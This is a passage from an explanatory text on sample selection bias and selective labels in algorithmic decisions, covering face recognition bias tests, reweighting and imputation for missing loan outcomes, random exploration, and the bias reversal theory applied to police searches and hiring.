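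Guessing gender is a different task from recognising who someone is, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate a police search is. But according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to begin measuring group differences in face recognition in 2019. NIST found such differences in most of the algorithms it tested that year.

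### Face recognition tests in 2025 and 2026

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. It can miss a true match, or it can match photographs of two different people, which is called a false positive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to misidentification as of March 2026.

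In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software that police forces use to search the Police National Database. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and added about 180,000 police custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. To measure false positives, they searched for each volunteer in a database that didn't contain that person and counted how often the software returned somebody else. To measure correct matches, they searched with the volunteer's photograph back in the database.

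| | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, threshold 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Correct match found, threshold 0.8 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| False positives, threshold 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct match found, threshold 0.9 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 90.1% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly one in ten searches for Black women returned a stranger. Only 60 Black women took part, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white volunteers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but caused more missed matches, especially for Black volunteers. A false positive may draw an innocent person into an investigation, and a missed match may let a suspect escape attention. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets.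 Most of their photographs were of good quality, so blurry images from security cameras could produce different rates.

A false positive endangers a stranger in the database, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photograph. The list of suspects therefore depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. With equal numbers of searches from all six groups and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong matches and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

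According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police search roughly 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month, and trained staff must check every possible match. Biometric Update reports that police were using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and that its maker, Cognitec, says upgrades since 5.5 have greatly reduced the bias. The government has bought a replacement from Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) states that the new algorithm has accurate settings at which performance doesn't vary significantly between groups.

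When a difference between groups is not statistically significant, it can mean that the groups are alike or that the test was too small to tell. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the difference in false alerts between groups was not statistically significant. But false alerts were rare at that threshold. Only three volunteers caused one, even with a watchlist of 180,000 people, and three cases can't show much about group differences. At a threshold of 50, false alerts were common enough to compare, and they differed significantly by ethnicity and gender.

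NIST's tests are much larger. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes results for one algorithm that compares pairs of good-quality portraits. At a fixed threshold, the algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The estimated false match rate for West African women was about 4 times that for Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

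Small false match rates add up when a search compares one photograph with everyone in a database. NIST gives a simplified example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. About 18% of searches for women who are not in the database would return a false match, compared with 0.8% of searches for men, even though women are a fifth of the database.

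More recent reports describe accurate systems that still have gaps. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk about NIST's work, Grother (2026) said that searches with a leading algorithm always succeed if the database contains a good, fairly recent photograph of the person, but listed demographics among the caveats. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that group differences persisted in NIST's latest results for comparing pairs of photographs.

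It is less certain how much of this comes from the training sample. NIST attributes the differences in false positives to developers who don't train on diverse data and don't train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. That fits the X-ray experiment, but NIST tests algorithms without examining how developers built them, so it can't measure how much each cause contributes. Missed matches often have another cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and that a badly adjusted camera can photograph very tall or short people at an awkward angle. Better photography would address these problems directly, though better training data might also help an algorithm cope with bad photographs.

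### Correcting a sample with weights

When selection depends only on recorded features, there is a standard correction. Each person in the sample gets a weight of 1/P(S = 1 | x), so that people who were unlikely to enter the data count for more. In the survey on the main square, each person from the centre gets a weight of 10 and each person from outside it a weight of 50. The interviewer met 320 supporters of the ban from the centre and 36 from outside. Their weighted total is

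320 × 10 + 36 × 50 = 5,000,

which is half the town's 10,000 residents, as it should be. A lender can train a model in the same way by minimising

Σ (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² / P(S = 1 | xᵢ).

The weights work because they cancel the selection probability in the definition of the biased sample. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) credits Zadrozny (2004) with describing this correction for machine learning. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* uses a version of it to estimate Japanese labour statistics from biased transaction data. Computing the weights requires information from outside the sample, such as census counts of the people in each area. If group membership affects both selection and the outcome, the weights may also have to account for it, which is difficult if nobody recorded it.

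Reweighting can make a sample representative on average, but it adds no new people. If group B is 20% of the population and 5% of a sample of 1,000, each of its 50 members counts four times. The overall average is then about as precise as one from a random sample of 680 people. If the sample contains only one person from B, that person represents a fifth of the population, and the average is about as precise as one from a random sample of 25. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites research showing that errors from weighting can become extremely large when selection bias is strong.

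If people from B had no chance of entering the sample, their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, so the method fails. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) explicitly assumes that every selection probability is greater than zero. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) notes that filling in missing outcomes is also difficult when they are missing for an entire subpopulation. A hospital that has never treated people from a remote region can assume that they resemble its patients, but it cannot test that assumption with its own records. Lenders face a similar difficulty with the applicants they refuse, whose repayment they never observe.

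Weighting also fails when selection depends on the outcome or on unrecorded facts related to it. In the postal survey, 9% of people in the centre and 6.5% of people outside it reply. Weighting by area reduces the apparent support for the ban from 67% to 63%, but the true figure is 50%. The weights correct the mix of areas but not opponents' greater reluctance to reply. To detect the remaining error, the town needs an independent figure, such as a referendum result, or must work hard to reach some of the people who didn't reply.

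### When more data helps

Collecting more data from the same source makes estimates more precise, including those for small groups. If a lender's sample grows from 10,000 loans to a million and group B's share stays at 2%, B has 20,000 loans instead of 200, enough to estimate its repayment rates well. The group's small share does much less harm in a very large sample, as long as selection depends only on recorded features and the model can fit B's pattern.

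The same growth doesn't help the patients who receive a 10.5 mg dose, because the average stays the same. It doesn't help the postal survey either. With a million residents instead of 10,000 and the same reply rates, the town would receive 75,000 replies and be almost certain that 67% of people support the ban. If 400 randomly chosen residents all answered, the result would usually be within 5 percentage points of the truth.

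The source of new records therefore matters more than their number. Street Bump, an app that reported bumps as people drove, could have gathered millions more reports from wealthy neighbourhoods without finding any potholes on streets where nobody had the app. The city would have learned more from a few drives through those streets with the app running.

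## Outcomes known only for the people selected

A lender can't easily check whether the people it refused would have repaid, because they never had a loan to repay. Repayment is a selective label, meaning a label that exists only for people who received a certain decision. The term comes from Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where the main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, employers see the job performance of only the people they hire. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists further examples from medical testing, child welfare and social media moderation.

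A tax agency learns whether a return is false only if it audits the return. Unlike a lender, it therefore knows outcomes only for people who received the unwelcome decision. Its unseen mistakes are the cheats it didn't audit, whereas a lender's are the reliable applicants it rejected.

Applicants are missing from a loan book because somebody expected them to default, which is what the model has to predict, whereas people may be missing from hospital records because they live far away. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain how this affects training in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. The lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with features X repays, but the loan book gives P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among applicants with those features whom the lender approved (D = 1).

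Among applicants with the same record, those approved and the whole group have the same chance of repaying if approval depended only on recorded features. The two chances can differ widely if loan officers also relied on impressions they never wrote down. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. An officer interviews them and approves the 40 who explain their finances well, and 36 of those repay. Another 30 would have repaid among the 60 rejected. The true repayment rate for people with this record is therefore 66%, but a model trained only on the approved loans estimates 90%. If the model replaces the officer and approves anyone with an estimated repayment chance of at least 86%, it will approve all 100 applicants, and 34 of them will default.

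### The loan table without the missing outcomes

The loan table at the start showed how many refused applicants would have repaid. A real lender sees only this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved, repaid | 450 | 180 |
| Approved, did not repay | 50 | 20 |
| Refused, would repay | ? | ? |
| Refused, would not repay | ? | ? |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 20% |
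| **Precision** | 90% | 90% |
| **True positive rate** | ? | ? |

Both groups now show 90% repayment, and the 45-point gap in true positive rates is no longer visible. The gap in selection rates remains, but the lender can attribute it to fewer of B's applicants being creditworthy. That explanation is false, since 600 people in each group would repay, but the loan records can't be used to disprove it because they are consistent with any share of creditworthy applicants in B from 18% to 98%.

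An auditor might drop the people with missing outcomes and calculate the true positive rates from the rest. Everyone in the remaining data who repaid had been approved, so the rates are 450/450 and 180/180, or 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a decision-maker always satisfies equal opportunity when it is measured only among the people it accepted, however unequal its decisions were. They also examine accuracy parity (the same share of correct decisions in each group) and qualification parity (the same share of people with the outcome in each group). Accepted people can fail to meet these two standards, but parity among them doesn't imply parity in the population.

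The automatic pass applies to a lender that judges its own approvals. A new model tested on an old lender's borrowers may reject some who repaid, so its true positive rates can differ between groups. Those rates still describe only people the old lender approved.

In a lending simulation based on American credit scores, Valdrighi and colleagues showed how this can disable methods meant to promote fairness. They trained several algorithms to make loans, including some designed to also reduce the gap in true positive rates. These algorithms measured the gap only among accepted applicants, where it was always zero, so they made no correction. Their true gaps ranged from 30 to 41 percentage points, similar to that of an algorithm designed only to maximize profit. When one of them was given every applicant's true outcome, its gap fell to about 5 points.

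### Filling in the missing outcomes

One remedy is to predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid and to treat the prediction as the label. Statisticians call this imputation. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in the predictions distort the comparison between groups. For qualification parity, write r for a group's rejection rate and e for the average error on its rejected members, meaning the predicted share who would repay minus the true share. Then

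measured gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B).

Suppose the lender predicts that 30% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid. That is correct for A (150 of 500) but 22.5 points too low for B (420 of 800). The true gap is zero because 60% of each group would repay. The measured gap is

0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.8 × (−22.5) = 18 points.

Group A still appears to be 60% creditworthy, but the error makes B appear to be only 42% creditworthy, which is less than the actual share. The same error raises B's apparent true positive rate from 30% to 43% (180 out of 420). This makes the lender look fairer than it is, because the gap in true positive rates shrinks from 45 points to 32.

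Even equal prediction errors can distort the comparison between groups. If the predictions were 10 points too high for refused applicants in both groups, B would seem 3 points more creditworthy than A because more of B's figures are predictions. A lender can reduce the distortion by predicting better or by rejecting fewer people from groups whose outcomes it predicts badly. Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm that does both. In the lending simulation, it kept the gap in true positive rates to 5 points or less without seeing the hidden outcomes. But the simulated lender made less money. Starting from 1,000 units, it held about 1,250 on average, compared with about 1,625 when it pursued only profit.

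Imputation assumes that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded features. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing this problem as a consultant to a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no record when they had refused an applicant whom the model would have approved. The officers may have had good reasons for refusing these applicants that weren't in the data, so predictions based on the data could be wrong for them.

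Inverse-probability weighting, the correction described for incomplete samples, relies on the same assumption. Here it weights each borrower by the inverse of their chance of approval, so borrowers who were less likely to be approved count for more. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows how to use such weights to estimate error rates for the whole population when everyone's features are available. Lenders often have these features because refused applicants filled in the same forms as everyone else.

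Weighting can't represent people who had no chance of entering the data, and De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels usually involve such people. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no weight can make released defendants represent them. A strict lending threshold has the same effect. In the loan example, everyone who scored 0.90 got a loan and nobody who scored 0.525 did. The lender could confirm that 90% of the first group repaid but had no borrowers from the second group to weight more heavily.

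### Learning from the people who made the decisions

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using human judgement where outcomes are missing. They first train a model to predict the human experts' decisions, which are known for every case. If the model predicts that people with certain features have almost no chance of selection, the researchers assume the experts are right and record the outcome the experts expected. They then apply inverse-probability weights to the remaining cases.

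They tested the idea on calls to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the model had to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, the extra labels made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because few of the workers' decisions not to investigate were predictable enough to qualify. The researchers then altered the data so that workers consistently and correctly screened out many more cases. A model trained only on investigated cases generalised badly to the screened-out ones, which a test on investigated cases alone would not have revealed. Adding the extra labels fixed the problem.

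De-Arteaga and colleagues could not use the altered data to test what happens when experts agree and are wrong, because they had made the experts right in it. They left shared misconceptions and biases to future work. In the loan table, if every officer refuses the 800 applicants in B, the method records all of them as people who would default, although 420 would have repaid. If it does the same for A's refused applicants, both true positive rates return to 100%, as they would if the auditor dropped the missing cases.

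Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which uses differences in strictness between human decision-makers to compare them with a model. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 while another releases 70. Researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released and have the model pick 20 to detain hypothetically. The other 70 really were released, so researchers know how many of them missed court and can compare that number with the number among the 70 people the strict judge released.

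Contraction works even if the judges noticed things that aren't in the data. But it can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and it fails if one judge systematically gets harder cases. Estimating a model's overall error exactly requires stronger conditions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out the conditions under which differences between decision-makers would make this possible, and describes them as overly strong.

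### Ranges instead of single estimates

A lender unwilling to make any of these assumptions can still calculate the best and worst cases. If all 500 refused applicants in A would have repaid, A's true positive rate is 450/950, or 47%. If none would have repaid, it is 100%. For B, the range is 18% to 100%. The gap between the groups could therefore be anything from 82 points in A's favour to 53 points in B's, a range too wide to be much help.

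A little outside knowledge narrows the range considerably. If figures from a more lenient lender suggest that between 30% and 60% of refused applicants in each group would repay, A's true positive rate lies between 60% and 75%, and B's between 27% and 43%. The exact gap is still unknown, but A's rate is at least 17 points higher.

D'Amour notes that, when comparing a new model with human decisions, the width of the range depends on how often the model would approve people whom the humans refused. If these people are 5% of applicants, the difference in overall error rates is uncertain by 10 percentage points. They raise the model's error rate by 5 points relative to the humans' if they would all default, and lower it by 5 points if they would all repay. A model that departs only slightly from current practice is therefore much easier to evaluate than one that would greatly expand lending.

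Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use ranges in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* to assess whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with a better one. This can matter legally in the United States, where an employer's selection procedure that disadvantages one group more than others can be unlawful, even if it is job-related, when another procedure would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect.

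Liu and colleagues assume that the existing algorithm's decision was correct wherever the outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favourable to it. If a rival algorithm still makes fewer errors in both groups, without a larger difference in selection rates, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu and colleagues can then construct a single rival that is guaranteed to be better. If no rival meets these conditions, the result is inconclusive, because the assumption may have made the existing algorithm look more accurate than it is.

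The test suits organisations where people sometimes overrule the algorithm. It assumes that every combination of features includes people with recorded good outcomes and people with recorded bad ones. The lender in the loan table doesn't meet this condition because it has no records for people who scored 0.525. If the test treated all of them as defaulters, any rival that approved one would seem to be making a mistake, so the test could never show that the lender was too strict. Liu and colleagues obtain a single estimate instead of a range only if the recorded features account for which labels are missing and everyone had a real chance of being labelled.

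### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to create the missing labels. A lender can approve a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. This is a form of exploration, making some uncertain choices to learn from them. Because chance decides which of these applicants get loans, officers' unrecorded impressions can't skew the sample.

If the lender in the table approved a random 10% of B's refused applicants, it would make 80 extra loans, of which about 42 would be repaid. It could then estimate that about 52.5% of the refused group would repay, usually to within 11 percentage points. That would narrow the range for B's true positive rate from between 18% and 100% to between about 26% and 35%.

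But the experiment is expensive. A bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, so the 38 defaults and 42 repayments would leave the lender with a net loss equal to the profit on 186 good loans. Its ordinary lending to both groups earns the equivalent of only 210. The result also would not justify approving everyone in B, since a repayment rate of 52.5% is far below the 86% the lender needs to break even. The lender hopes the new records will reveal features that separate the reliable applicants from the rest. If it could then find 300 more applicants in B with a repayment rate of 90%, it would earn the equivalent of 90 good loans each time it lent to a similar group, and the experiment would pay for itself by the third round.

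Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2022), try to limit the cost. Their lender approves everyone above the usual threshold, a random share of people between the threshold and a lower floor, and no one below the floor. With a floor of 0.5, the lender in the example would approve some of B's applicants at 0.525 and none of A's at 0.30. When the lender updates its estimates, it must use only the same random share of the borrowers above the threshold. Otherwise those borrowers would be overrepresented, and the estimates would be too high.

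Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores keeps overestimating, and that unlimited random approval corrects the error but costs more. Their compromise also corrects it if the scores of reliable and unreliable applicants each follow a distribution with a single peak and the lender's error comes from one unknown number, such as the average. The lender needs assumptions like these because it still learns nothing directly about people below the floor.

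Experiments cost less when each person is offered something smaller. Yang and colleagues' *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) considers micro-loans, credit cards with low limits and internships. If the 80 experimental loans were a tenth of the normal size, and gains and losses shrank in proportion, the lender would lose about 19 units instead of 186. But a small loan is a less reliable test, because someone who repays it on time might still default on a large one. In the paper's model, giving everyone in the experiment the full loan corrects the data faster, though under certain conditions it costs more.

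### Who pays for the missing information

The party that benefits from better data is often not the one that pays for it. D'Amour points out that lending to someone who defaults mainly hurts the lender, while refusing someone who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant. The lender sees only the first kind of mistake, so it has little commercial reason to experiment with lending to people it would normally refuse, unless it expects to find enough profitable customers among them. A regulator that wants the information may have to require or subsidise the experiment.

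Experimental loans can also hurt borrowers, because those who can't repay end up with a debt and a damaged credit record. The lender has selected people it considers likely to default, so it has some responsibility to keep the loans small and the penalties mild. People who miss out on an experimental loan are no worse off than before, although they may reasonably resent losing a lottery to someone with the same score.

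In fraud checks, exploration means auditing people at random, which takes up some honest taxpayers' time and worries them. This may be acceptable if audits are short and everyone faces the same chance of one. Random audits are much harder to defend if officials can stop someone's benefits on suspicion alone while they investigate.

Bail is the clearest case where random decisions are unacceptable. Randomly releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous could get someone hurt who never agreed to be in an experiment. Jailing people at random would take away their liberty and also hide the outcome that researchers want to see. Valdrighi and colleagues tested their algorithm on bail decisions only in a simulation, and acknowledge that learning by trial may be infeasible when the consequences are severe.

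Researchers can randomise the advice instead of the release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance decided whether a judge saw a risk assessment's recommendation. In every case, the judge decided whether to release the defendant without payment or set cash bail. The researchers couldn't observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved if released without it, but they could still work out whether the advice reduced the judge's errors.

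Write c for the share of defendants given cash bail, f for the share released without payment who then offend, and p for the share of all defendants who would offend if released without payment. The judge makes one kind of error by releasing people who offend, which is f. The other is setting cash bail for people who would not have offended. Of the defendants given cash bail, p − f would have offended, so the second kind of error is c − (p − f). Adding the two gives

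error rate = 2f + c − p.

Nobody knows p, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the advice, so it cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. The records contain both f and c. The method assumes that showing the judge the advice affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which might not hold if the judge told defendants about the advice.

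Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They could calculate only a range for how the risk assessment would have performed alone, because it sometimes recommended release when the judge set cash bail. Even so, the range was narrow enough to show that the assessment alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. Compared with the judge, it tended to recommend cash bail for more people who would not have offended. The trial gives no outcomes for defendants who would have received cash bail with or without the advice, so p and the judge's own error rate remain unknown.

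## When a model inherits the bias of the people who chose its data

Loan officers, recruiters and police officers decide whose outcomes enter the records, and some of them are prejudiced. According to the saying "bias in, bias out", a model trained on such records will pick up the prejudice. A British medical school's experience in the 1980s is an example. The school had far more applicants than places, so it developed a program to sort them and trained it on its own past admission decisions. The people who made those decisions had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) reports that Britain's Commission for Racial Equality noted that the program replicated the selectors' discrimination.

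That program learned to predict whom the selectors would admit. One trained to predict which admitted students would do well might have behaved differently. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model can inherit a prejudice or reverse it, depending on what it predicts and whose records it learns from.

### Three models from the same police searches

Rambachan and Roth's main example is police officers who search pedestrians for contraband, such as drugs. The example has three premises. Nobody learns whether a person was carrying contraband unless an officer searches them, so the data have selective labels. Officers search members of one group on weaker suspicion. They also notice cues, such as nervous behaviour, that nobody records.

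An officer gains 1 unit from finding contraband and pays a cost c for each search. Prejudiced officers also act as if searching a member of group B brought an extra benefit τ, whether out of dislike or because they misjudge the group. They search a member of B when

P(contraband | everything the officer sees) ≥ c − τ,

and a member of A when the same probability is at least c. If c is 0.20 and τ is 0.15, the threshold is 20% for A and 5% for B.

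Suppose half the people in each group show a suspicious cue and carry contraband 30% of the time, while the rest carry it 10% of the time. Both groups therefore carry contraband 20% of the time overall. Officers with these thresholds search only people with the cue in A, but everyone in B. For every 100 people in each group, they find contraband on 15 of the 50 they search in A and 20 of the 100 they search in B. The records show each person's group but not the cue. A developer could use them to train any of three models:

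| Model | What it predicts | Records used | Group A | Group B | Group B if officers were unprejudiced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | Whether a search finds contraband | People searched | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Decision model | Whether officers search the person | Everyone | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Zero-fill model | Whether officers find contraband, counting unsearched people as carrying none | Everyone | 15% | 20% | 15% |

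If the police used the outcome model and searched everyone rated above 25%, they would search all of A and none of B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The other two models rate B as riskier, so they inherit the officers' prejudice.

Both models are right about B, because officers searched everyone in that group. The outcome model overrates A's risk by 10 percentage points because it was trained only on A's more suspicious half. The zero-fill model underrates A's risk because it counts everyone officers didn't search as carrying nothing.

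### Why the direction changes

The proof compares people who look the same in the records. Write m for their average chance of carrying contraband and U for the difference between one person's chance, as the officer sees it, and that average. For group B, the outcome model's estimate is

m + the average of U among people with m + U ≥ c − τ.

As prejudice grows, the threshold c − τ falls and officers start to search people who seem less suspicious than anyone they searched before. Adding these people lowers the average or leaves it unchanged. Once officers search everyone, the average of U is zero and the estimate equals m.

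The other two models' estimates move in the opposite direction. A lower threshold means that officers search a larger share of the group, so the decision model, which predicts searches, gives a higher estimate. The extra searches can only add to the contraband found, so the zero-fill model's estimate rises or stays the same.

The theorem compares more prejudiced officers with less prejudiced ones, so it doesn't guarantee that B will have a lower estimate than A. If members of B carried contraband 50% of the time with the cue and 30% without it, searching everyone would lower B's estimate from 50% to 40%, which is still above A's 30%.

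Rambachan and Roth argue that if a model trained on prejudiced officers' searches is unfair to B, the same kind of model trained on unprejudiced officers' searches must be at least as unfair. Compared with the first model, it would search at least as many members of B and treat A the same. They don't claim that the outcome model treats B fairly.

### Prejudiced hiring managers

In hiring, prejudice produces fewer records of the disadvantaged group rather than more, but the same argument applies. Suppose that in both groups, 20% of applicants with the same CV are outstanding at interview and would succeed in the job 90% of the time. Another 40% are good and would succeed 60% of the time, and 40% are weak and would succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is then 54% in each group. Managers hire the outstanding and good applicants from A but only the outstanding ones from B, and they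 don't record their interview impressions.

An outcome model trained on the performance of the people hired rates A at 70% and B at 90%. A decision model rates them at 60% and 20%, and a zero-fill model rates them at 42% and 18%.

Prejudice made the outcome model's estimate for B more accurate in the police example, but here it makes the estimate less accurate, because the model overrates A by 16 points and B by 36. If the firm hired everyone in B because of the 90% rating, only 54% would succeed. Equally able applicants from A could lose jobs as a result, so reversing a prejudice doesn't make a model fair.

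The effect can also undermine efforts to help a group. If managers lowered their standards for B and hired everyone, an outcome model would rate B at 54% and A at 70%. Rambachan and Roth note that a model trained on records shaped by affirmative action could disadvantage the group the policy favoured.

The outcome model may not be the more profitable choice for a firm. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, considers a firm that hires from a disadvantaged group using records from a prejudiced decision-maker. Jin proves that the outcome model and the decision model are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. The firm earns more with the outcome model below that level and more with the decision model above it.

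The extreme cases suggest why. If the decision-maker accepted everyone, the outcome model would learn from a representative sample of the group, while the decision model would recommend everybody. If the decision-maker accepted only applicants who were almost certain to succeed, the outcome model would overrate nearly everyone else, while the decision model would recommend hardly anybody. An unprejudiced firm could therefore profit from using the decision model where prejudice is worst, even though that model inherits the prejudice.

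### A simulation with New York data

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which let police stop, question and search people on the street. The records cover more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. The researchers used only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, as the cue that a developer would not see.

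They used one part of the data to fit a formula that predicted, from these reasons and other facts, who was carrying contraband. From the other part, they removed the searches of people whose predicted risk fell below a cut-off, as if officers had let those people go. They set different cut-offs for Black and white people to create datasets with varying degrees of prejudice. Each dataset kept half the searches, and the share involving Black people ranged from 80% to 95%.

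The researchers then trained all three models on each dataset, leaving out the officers' reasons. As prejudice increased, the outcome model placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of its predictions, while the decision model and the zero-fill model placed more.

The simulation shows that the results can hold with real features and a limited number of records, a case the theorems don't cover. It provides little evidence about whether New York officers behaved as the theory assumes, because the researchers built the thresholds into the data.

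### Wrong labels and poor judgement

Bias reversal depends on correct labels. Officers might plant evidence on members of B or ignore evidence against members of A. In the search example, 20 of the 100 people searched in B carry contraband. If officers planted contraband on ten of the other 80, the outcome model would rate both groups at 30%, and any further planting would make B look riskier than A. If officers instead overlooked a third of A's contraband, the model would rate both groups at 20%.

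Job performance is even easier to record wrongly, because the manager who hired someone may also write the review. If managers recorded only three quarters of B's successful hires as successes, the outcome model's rating of B would fall from 90% to 67.5%, just below A's 70%.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which biased labels were a more serious problem than having too few records from a group. The experiments don't test bias reversal, but they are a reason to check the labels before relying on it.

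The theory also assumes that decision-makers can tell stronger candidates from weaker ones within each group. Some stereotypes don't affect this ability. A manager who wrongly thinks every applicant from B is 30 percentage points less likely to succeed makes the same choices as one who sets a higher threshold for B, so the reversal still occurs. But a stereotype can also lead managers to choose the wrong people. Suppose managers judge A's applicants well but can't tell which of B's are stronger, and they hire 60% of each group, choosing B's hires at random. B's hires then succeed 54% of the time and A's 70%, so the outcome model would rate B lower even though the groups are equally able.

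Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are less reliable for one group, may lead to different conclusions. But they prove that more prejudice makes the outcome model more favourable to B even when officers make random errors, as long as those errors are unrelated to the person's real risk and hidden cues and follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve.

### Too few records and no hidden cues

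The theorems describe the best possible prediction from unlimited data, but prejudice in hiring leaves few records to learn from. If ten applicants from B have the same CV, the managers in the example hire two. There is a 19% chance that at least one of them fails, which would cut the estimate for B from 90% to 50% or less. If managers hire nobody from B, there is no estimate, and the theorem excludes that case.

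The third premise, that decision-makers use unrecorded cues, can also fail. If the police records included the suspicious cue, the outcome model would rate people with the cue at 30% in both groups, however prejudiced the officers were. Prejudice would change the number of records, but not how the cue relates to the outcome within them.

Something like this may have happened at a large American company studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), which used data on 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters decided whom to interview from applicants' online submissions, without meeting them. Li and colleagues trained a model only on people the company had interviewed, to predict which applicants it would hire if it interviewed them. Black and Hispanic applicants received 9.4% of the recruiters' interviews but would have received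 only 4.2% under the model.

Li and colleagues could test whether recruiters were using unrecorded cues because applicants were assigned to recruiters at random and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters were using such cues to spot talent, the stricter ones should have picked better candidates. But the company hired no larger a share of the candidates picked by strict recruiters than of those picked by lenient ones. Without useful unrecorded cues, recruiters' prejudice could not cause bias reversal.

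The results don't contradict Rambachan and Roth. Their theorem compares degrees of prejudice, and the results don't show whether these recruiters were prejudiced. The small number of hires may also have mattered. The company hired roughly 530 people, about 0.6% of applicants, and less than 5% of those hired were Black or Hispanic. The model therefore had fewer than 30 examples of successful applicants from these groups.

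The label, whether an applicant was hired, was another possible source of bias because it depends on managers' opinions as well as on whether the applicant accepts the job. When Li and colleagues trained a model to predict job offers instead, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell below 2%. Applicants turning down offers therefore can't be the whole explanation, but managers' opinions could still be part of it.

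### Models that cannot use group membership

If the law forbids a model to use race, whether bias reversal still occurs depends on how well other features predict a person's group. Removing race changes nothing if they predict it perfectly. If they don't predict it at all, the outcome model in the search example has to give everyone the same rating of 23%, because officers found contraband in 35 of 150 searches.

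In between, prejudice against B can benefit A. Suppose 90% of group A live in the east of a city and 90% of group B live in the west. People with the cue carry contraband 30% of the time everywhere. People without it carry contraband 10% of the time in the east and 5% in the west. Officers search anyone from B with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband, but people from A only if they show the cue. They therefore search everyone from B in the east, and everyone else only if they show the cue.

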